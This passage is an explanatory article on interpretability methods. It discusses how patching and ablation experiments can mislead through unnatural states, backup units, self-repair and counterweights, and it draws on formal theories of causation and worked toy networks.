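The learned direction reduced the preference by 140.7%, but patching the entire residual stream, which contains that direction, reduced it by only 123.6%. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) explain in *Whose Effect Is It?* that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole state. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole when the other parts partly counteract it.

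The copying network follows this rule exactly. Patching all three hidden units from input 5 into input 1 raises the output by 4. The direction that raises h₁ and h₂ together contributes +4, the perpendicular direction that raises h₁ and lowers h₂ contributes −4, and h₃ contributes +4. Some other directions have larger effects, and the largest raises the output by about 8.3, to 9.3, although the input that supplied the activations produces an output of only 5.

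A training objective that keeps rewarding larger effects will favour such directions. On film reviews, distributed alignment search learned a direction just before the output of the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B, and patching along that direction had three times the effect of patching the whole state. The ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8 in the six small models that Tanyel and Ayvaz tested on this task. When they changed only the objective, to match the whole state's effect, the learned effect came close to that target across 14 models. Inside the networks, the usual objective also produced effects at places where patching the whole state had no significant effect.

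They recommend whole-state patching as a reference because it involves no training and transfers only what the network computed at that point. Comparing a learned direction against it is a useful check, but passing doesn't prove that the direction reflects a real mechanism. The misleading direction in the copying network passes, because patching it has exactly the same effect as patching the whole state.

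### States that no input produces

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that unnatural states also arise without a learned direction. Suppose a network's natural states fill a circle of radius 1, with the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) on its edge. Copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. They also found that, for three common methods applied to language models, including sparse autoencoder reconstruction, the distance between natural and altered states was larger than the ordinary variation among natural states.

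Adding the average difference between two classes to a network's state can switch on a silent unit. In one example, a small network assigns an input to class A if the sum of three ReLU units is above zero, and otherwise to class B. Each class has two possible inputs. A researcher adds the average difference between the classes to each class B state to test whether that difference represents the class.

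| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first input | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second input | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, either input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first input, plus the difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second input, plus the difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The experiment seems to succeed because both altered states count as class A, but the first counts only because of unit 3, which is inactive on all four natural inputs.

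Grant and colleagues suggest moving the altered state to the nearest mixture of natural class A states. This turns unit 3 off, and the network no longer outputs class A, which they take as confirmation that the original effect was an artefact. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the nearest mixture is the midpoint of the two class A states, and the network assigns that midpoint to class B. An average of natural states may not behave like any of them, which is also a reason to be cautious about mean ablation.

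An ablation can give a correct result even if it takes the network off-distribution. Li and Janson point out that the other neurons in a layer usually come close to determining any one neuron's value, so nearly every ablation creates a combination of values that the network has never produced. The difference matters only if later layers respond to it. Grant and colleagues similarly call a change harmless to many claims if later layers ignore it.

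A patch can also seem harmless in one context and matter in another. In an extension of the three-unit example, the patched network chooses class A when a separate context value is below 0.75. Above 0.75, the activation of unit 3 combines with the context value, and the network chooses a third class. Without the patch, it would choose the third class only when the context value was above 1. Researchers should therefore repeat a patch in several contexts, although no finite set of contexts can rule out every such interaction.

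### Separating mechanisms from artefacts

Researchers should give an inactive unit a value that the unit takes on real inputs, preferably ones similar to the input being tested. Noising with a paired input provides such a value. The middle of a unit's range can be less natural than the ends, as it is for D.

Researchers can then measure how far the whole patched state is from the nearest natural states and check whether the patch turns on later ReLU units that are inactive on all natural inputs of the same kind. Almost every patch creates some difference, so the useful comparison is with control patches of similar size. Grant and colleagues also trained a direction-finding method to keep altered states close to natural ones. On artificial data, this cut a measure of divergence from 0.032 to 0.007 without reducing accuracy, but they warn that smaller divergence doesn't rule out an active hidden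 pathway.

Varying the dose can reveal an effect that needs an unnatural strength. Raising D gradually on a known name lowers y steadily, and the network starts to decline once D passes one third, well within its natural range. Suppose another unit, E, never exceeds 1 on real inputs, and the output is

y = 1 − 3 × ReLU(E − 2)

The output does not change at E = 1, but it falls to −23 at E = 10. A researcher who multiplied activations by ten, as some experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku did, would see a large effect that does not occur when the network runs normally.

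A dose test can also show that a unit's effect is more complicated than helping or hurting. Park and colleagues varied the strength of a group of attention heads that had emerged in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B during training on school arithmetic. Strengthening the heads by 30% raised the score on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, from 56 to 60, but halving their strength raised it to 63. If the heads simply helped or hurt on these problems, the two changes should have had opposite effects. Both changes lowered the score on the harder AIME problems, and halving the heads' strength cut it from 13.3 to 3.3, or from four correct answers to one.

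The most convincing confirmation comes from an unmodified input that activates the unit. Any unknown name activates D, and the question about Michael Batkin activates the "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. No input activates unit 3 in the classifier or h₂ in the copying network, so neither can be confirmed this way.

A natural input changes many units at once, so the behaviour could have another cause. The researcher should also turn the unit off on that input and check that the behaviour weakens. If the behaviour barely changes, that doesn't always rule the unit out, because other units may produce the same behaviour without it.

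## Units that matter only when other units are removed

A behaviour can survive the ablation of the unit that normally produces it, because a second unit takes over. If the second unit is inactive on every ordinary input, no choice of ordinary inputs will reveal it. There are no active inputs to test it on, and a random sample will not include any. Its activation is also the same on any two ordinary prompts, so a gradient estimate between them is zero.

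A network of three lines has this property. Let s be 0 or 1, and let

A = s

B = ReLU(s − A)

y = A + B

A copies the signal, so s − A is always 0 and B is always off. The table gives the results of ablating A and B when s = 1.

| Intervention | A | B | y | Change in y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Set A to 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Set B to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Set both to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

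Setting B to 0 changes nothing because B is already 0. Setting A to 0 removes its contribution of 1, but B then rises to 1 and replaces it. Only ablating both units together shows that y depends on them.

Forcing B on raises y by 1 for either value of s. This shows that B is connected to the output, like h₂ in the copying network, but not that B stands in for A.

### Total and direct effects

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, separate two measures of a unit's importance. The total effect is the change in output when a researcher replaces the unit's activation and lets all later units respond, as in an ordinary ablation. The direct effect is the change when the researcher replaces the activation but holds every other unit at its original value. The difference is compensation by later units:

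total effect = direct effect + compensation

For A with s = 1, this is 0 = −1 + 1. Removing A while holding B at 0 isolates the direct effect of −1. In this network, that is the same as ablating both units, because B's original value is 0.

In a language model, one ordinary run is enough to estimate every layer's direct effect. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, and the model's last step rescales the stream and converts it into logits. Passing one layer's output through this step, with the rescaling factor held fixed, gives that layer's direct contribution to the logits. Only units at the final token directly affect the prediction of the next word, since units at earlier tokens affect it only through attention heads.

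### Two stone-throwers

Mueller argues that ablating one unit at a time systematically misses redundant causes. This method counts C as a cause of E only if E would not have happened without C. Philosophers have long known that this criterion fails in cases such as two children, Suzy and Billy, throwing stones at a bottle. In overdetermination, both stones hit at the same moment and either alone would have broken the bottle. In preemption, Suzy's stone breaks the bottle first, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw in both cases, so the criterion misses her throw as a cause.

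A and B are a case of preemption, because A's activity keeps B off. A network with overdetermination could have two units, A₁ and A₂, that both equal s, and the output

y = min(1, A₁ + A₂)

When s = 1, removing either unit leaves y at 1. Both units are active, though, so a researcher who reads the activations will still see them.

B compensates fully when A is ablated, so ablating either unit alone has zero effect. Mueller writes that in preemption, single ablations find the main cause and miss only the backup, which is true if the backup compensates only partially.

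Overdetermination may be harder to find than preemption. With preemption, a researcher who knows the main unit can remove it and look for what changes, but with overdetermination it isn't clear where to start. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. The effects of units that push the output the same way usually add up, so removing any one of them does measurable damage. Mueller still takes the risk seriously, because models may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, and single ablations would then consistently miss the more redundant kinds.

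### Which conditions a test may hold fixed

Most people say that Suzy's throw broke the bottle, even though it would have broken anyway. Formal theories of causation justify this by asking whether her throw makes a difference under a contingency, meaning an assumed setting of the other variables. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, compares three versions of a definition that he first developed with Judea Pearl. They differ in the contingencies they allow:

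| Version | Values that other variables may take |
|---|---|
| 2001 | Any values, provided that the cause still produces the effect under them, even when unchanged variables go back to their actual values |
| 2005 | As in 2001, but the cause must also produce the effect when only some of the assumed changes are made |
| 2015 | Only the values they actually had |

Under the 2015 version, we can hold fixed the fact that Billy's stone did not hit the bottle. The bottle would then stay whole without Suzy's throw, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because the bottle would still break without it, whichever actual facts we hold fixed. The corresponding test in the network holds B at its actual value of 0 and removes A. This lowers y, so the test identifies A as a cause.

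With no restriction on contingencies, Billy's throw would also be a cause, since it would have been decisive if Suzy had not thrown. The 2001 version restricts contingencies, but Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, describes its constraints as "too liberal". Suppose one person loads a gun that nobody fires, while another loads and fires a second gun and kills a prisoner. The 2001 version counts loading the unfired gun as a cause of the death, because it would have mattered if someone had fired that gun and the actual killer had done nothing. The 2005 version fixes this case but not all others. If a candidate wins by 17 votes to 2, with a third candidate on zero, it counts the two votes against the winner as causes of the victory. Had eight of the winner's voters backed the third candidate, the result would have been 9–2–8, and either of the two voters who opposed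 the winner could have produced a tie by switching to the third candidate.

Almost any unit with a path to a neural network's output will matter under some setting of the other units, and a researcher is free to choose that setting. If unit B matters once unit A is removed, B can produce the output, but it may not help produce it on ordinary inputs.

The 2015 version treats overdetermination differently. If lightning and a dropped match are each enough to start a forest fire, neither counts as a cause alone, but the two together do. Under this version, the natural test for A₁ and A₂ is to ablate them together.

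Whether a unit counts as part of the cause can also depend on the replacement values. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017) describes a case where Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a full one. If Julie could have given nothing, changing her dose alone would have saved Bob, so the 2015 version doesn't count Jane as part of the cause. If Julie's only alternative was half a dose, saving Bob would have required changing both doses, so Jane does count. Switching from zero to mean ablation could change a unit's status in the same way.

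Dyrkolbotn also objects that the test for Suzy relies on an impossible situation, because in the model Billy never misses an intact bottle. Holding B at 0 when s = 1 and A = 0 likewise puts the network in an off-distribution state. Dyrkolbotn would rather treat Billy's miss as evidence that something blocked his throw. In a network, the comparable evidence is a suppressing connection from A to B, which a researcher can confirm by removing A and checking that B turns on.

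### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found backup units in GPT-2 small while studying the two-name task from earlier sections, in which John hands something over at a store and the model should name Mary as the recipient. The intact model preferred the correct name in 99.3% of 100,000 examples, and the correct name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the other name's.

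"Interpretability in the Wild" examines how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with "Mary", and traces most of this behaviour to 26 attention heads. Three of them, the name movers, copy the correct name to the output. When the researchers ablated these three, other heads that normally don't copy the name began to do so. The paper calls these backup name movers. Two further heads, the negative name movers, lower the score of the name that the name movers copy.

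The ablations replaced each head's output with its mean over sentences that had the same structure but three unrelated names, so that the mean would not preserve the information that one name occurs twice.

McGrath and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, using 1,209 prompts about facts. They replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on 15 other prompts, and measured the change in the logit of the model's preferred next word. In most layers, the total effect of ablation was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, since the damage could spread to later layers.

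In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the preferred word's score. This is called the Hydra effect. Some MLP layers also helped compensate for the ablation, because they normally lower the preferred word's score and lowered it less after the ablation.

In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. A layer with a direct effect of −1 would have a total effect of −0.3. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the direct effect explained 92% of the variance in compensation. These measurements cover whole layers of one model, and they don't identify the heads or neurons responsible.

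*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) measured self-repair in GPT-2 small during further training on the task with two names. Compensation for removing one name mover, head 9 in layer 9, grew roughly linearly, then changed abruptly. This early test covered only one head, but it suggests that training a model on a task can make single ablations less informative about that task.

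### Compensation that was there all along

The MLP layers in Chinchilla were already lowering the preferred word's score before any ablation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair in general works this way, and that ablation releases units that were already opposing the removed one rather than recruiting a backup.

They tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, all released in 2024. Each model judged whether a statement was true or false. In each, one or two neurons carried between 53% and 57% of the effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal in these core neurons on a scale λ. At λ = 1 the core has its ordinary activation, at λ = −1 it has its activation on a matching statement with the opposite answer, and at λ = 0 it is halfway between. They then measured how much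 each later unit contributed to the correct verdict. Between −1 and 1, the contribution followed a straight line:

contribution = own + γ × λ

A unit with a negative γ is a counterweight: its support for the verdict rises as the core's support falls. If own = −0.5 and γ = −1.5, the unit contributes −2 when the core is intact and −0.5 when λ = 0. An ablation that sets λ to 0 would show an improvement of 1.5, although the unit still opposes the verdict, just less strongly.

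Of the 81 units that the core could influence, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the contributions at two other values with a typical error of 9% of each unit's range. In GPT-2 small, the method could reach ten heads on the two-name task, and seven of them followed the same rule, all as counterweights. Rushing and Nanda had attributed part of self-repair to the rescaling before the model's last step, but the rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response in the cases that Ahmad and colleagues checked.

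A straight line with a negative slope does not, however, prove that a unit was opposing the core beforehand. In the three-line network, take s = 1 and s = 0 as the matching inputs and A as the core. Measured in the same way, B's contribution is

(1 − λ) / 2 = 0.5 − 0.5λ

This is a perfect line with γ = −0.5, so B would count as a counterweight, yet its contribution at λ = 1 is zero. The contribution in the intact model separates the two explanations. The paper features one counterweight from each model, and each had a negative contribution in the intact model, which is good evidence of opposition before any ablation. Other units were inert in the intact model, and a line for those units is compatible with a silent backup.

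Ahmad and colleagues studied one task and mainly selected units whose output promotes or suppresses words related to truth. They acknowledge that silent backups may exist elsewhere. To show that one exists, a researcher would have to find a unit that has almost no influence in the intact model but becomes active when other units are ablated.

Their scale also shows that an ordinary ablation can affect different inputs differently. Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 3 on true statements and 1 on false ones. The midpoint is 2, and zero is below both activations. Zero ablation therefore corresponds to λ = −2 on a true statement, which more than reverses the signal, and to λ = 2 on a false statement, which strengthens it. Averaging over both kinds of statement could hide a large effect, and the apparent self-repair would also differ between them.

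### AND, OR and additive gates

Patching in both directions between paired inputs, by noising and denoising, can reveal some kinds of redundancy without joint ablations. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use the difference between the two results to sort the connections into a receiving unit into three kinds of gate:

| Gate | When the receiving unit loses its effect | Found by noising | Found by denoising |
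|---|---|---|---|
| AND | After the loss of any one input | Yes | No |
| OR | Only after the loss of every input | No | Yes |
| ADDER | Gradually, with each input lost | Yes | Yes |

A test of this classification in GPT-2 small removed one or two connections into the same unit. For AND gates, removing two did about as much damage as removing one. For OR gates, removing one did little. For ADDER gates, removing two did much more damage than removing one. On the two-name task, the inputs to an OR gate nearly always came from heads with the same function, as expected of backups, while the inputs to an AND gate usually came from heads with different functions.

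Most methods for finding circuits use only noising, so they tend to leave out parts of OR gates. Chen and colleagues added denoising to three such methods and tested them on three tasks. Removing the resulting circuits damaged the model more than removing circuits of the same size found by noising alone, so the combined methods had missed fewer of the alternative routes. Their circuits also varied less between runs.

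The classification depends on where the researcher sets the cut-off. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising circuit, some ADDER connections will appear only in the noising circuit and look like AND connections. Chen and colleagues reduce this problem by giving both circuits the same number of connections. They also note that other kinds of gate may exist, such as an XOR gate, which is on when exactly one of its two inputs is on.

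This approach works well for overdetermination. Noising either A₁ or A₂ changes nothing, and denoising either one raises y from 0 to 1, so both appear as inputs to an OR gate. The approach does not find B, because B is 0 on both inputs. But noising A has no effect while denoising it raises y by 1, and from this mismatch the researcher can infer that something replaces A when A is missing.

### Choosing joint ablations

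GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. For neurons or sparse features, testing every pair is out of the question. A researcher can instead start from one known unit and let the network's response narrow the search:

1. Run the model normally and save every activation.
2. Ablate the known unit, run the model again, and list the later units that newly activate or whose contribution to the output changes.
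3. Ablate the known unit together with the units on the list, first as a group and then one at a time.
4. Repeat the search with the confirmed backups also ablated, until no new ones appear.

In the three-line network, the second step finds B immediately. The fourth step matters because a backup unit can have its own backup. If the network also had a unit C = ReLU(s − A − B) that fed into y, C would stay off when only A was ablated and turn on only when both A and B were ablated.

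The known unit may itself have a total effect of zero, as A does, so a researcher can choose starting units by their direct effect or by a mismatch between noising and denoising results.

To see whether two units are redundant, the researcher compares their joint effect with the sum of their separate effects:

interaction = effect(A and B) − effect(A) − effect(B)

For A and B, the score is −1 − 0 − 0 = −1. Units whose effects add would score 0. Removing more of a model tends to do more damage whether or not the units are related, so ablating the known unit together with randomly chosen active units gives a baseline.

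A counterweight requires a different second intervention. Suppose the known unit contributes 3 to the output and a counterweight contributes −2, so the original output is 1. When the known unit is removed, the counterweight's contribution rises to −0.5.

| Intervention | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the known unit | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Remove both | 0 | −1 |
| Remove the known unit, hold the counterweight at −2 | −2 | −3 |

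Setting both the known unit and the counterweight to zero makes the known unit look less important than removing it alone does, because this also removes the counterweight's opposing effect. Holding the counterweight at its original value gives the known unit's direct effect of −3. For a silent backup, the two methods give the same result because its original value is zero.

A list of units that newly activate after a removal will miss overdetermined units. Removing A₁ does not change the activation of A₂, which was already on, but it does change the effect of ablating A₂ from 0 to −1. The researcher can measure how much the effect of ablating each other unit grows once the known unit is removed. According to Ahmad and colleagues, a 2026 method called conditional co-ablation finds backups in this way. It takes more runs than reading activations, but far fewer than testing every pair. If the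 researcher knows neither A₁ nor A₂, there is no obvious unit to remove first. Mueller suggests a greedy search, which repeatedly adds to a set whichever unit increases the effect most. That could still fail here, because neither unit has any effect until the other is removed.

### Does a response to damage matter?

Critics can object that self-repair reveals little about how a model normally works because it is a response to damage. McGrath and colleagues similarly ask why a model would use parameters to recover from losing a layer, which never happens in ordinary use. Wang and colleagues had suspected dropout, a training method that switches off random units, but the Chinchilla model self-repairs despite being trained without it. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself occasionally breaks parts of a network, which would favour networks that can recover.

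The objection is right that B does not explain ordinary outputs, since y comes entirely from A when s = 1. But a researcher who ignored B would draw the wrong conclusion about A, because ablating A has no effect. Measuring what A normally does requires controlling for what B does when A is missing. The objection is weaker for counterweights, which affect the output of the intact model.

It also has little force when someone plans to change the model. Suppose a developer deletes a unit to remove a dangerous ability. People will then use the damaged network, and a backup unit could restore the ability.

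A unit that seems to be a pure backup may also have an ordinary role. Suppose that A = s × c, where c is 1 on nearly every input but 0 on a few unusual ones. When s = 1 and c = 0, A is off and B produces the output even though nothing has been ablated. Once a joint ablation has revealed B, the researcher can search a large sample for inputs that activate it.
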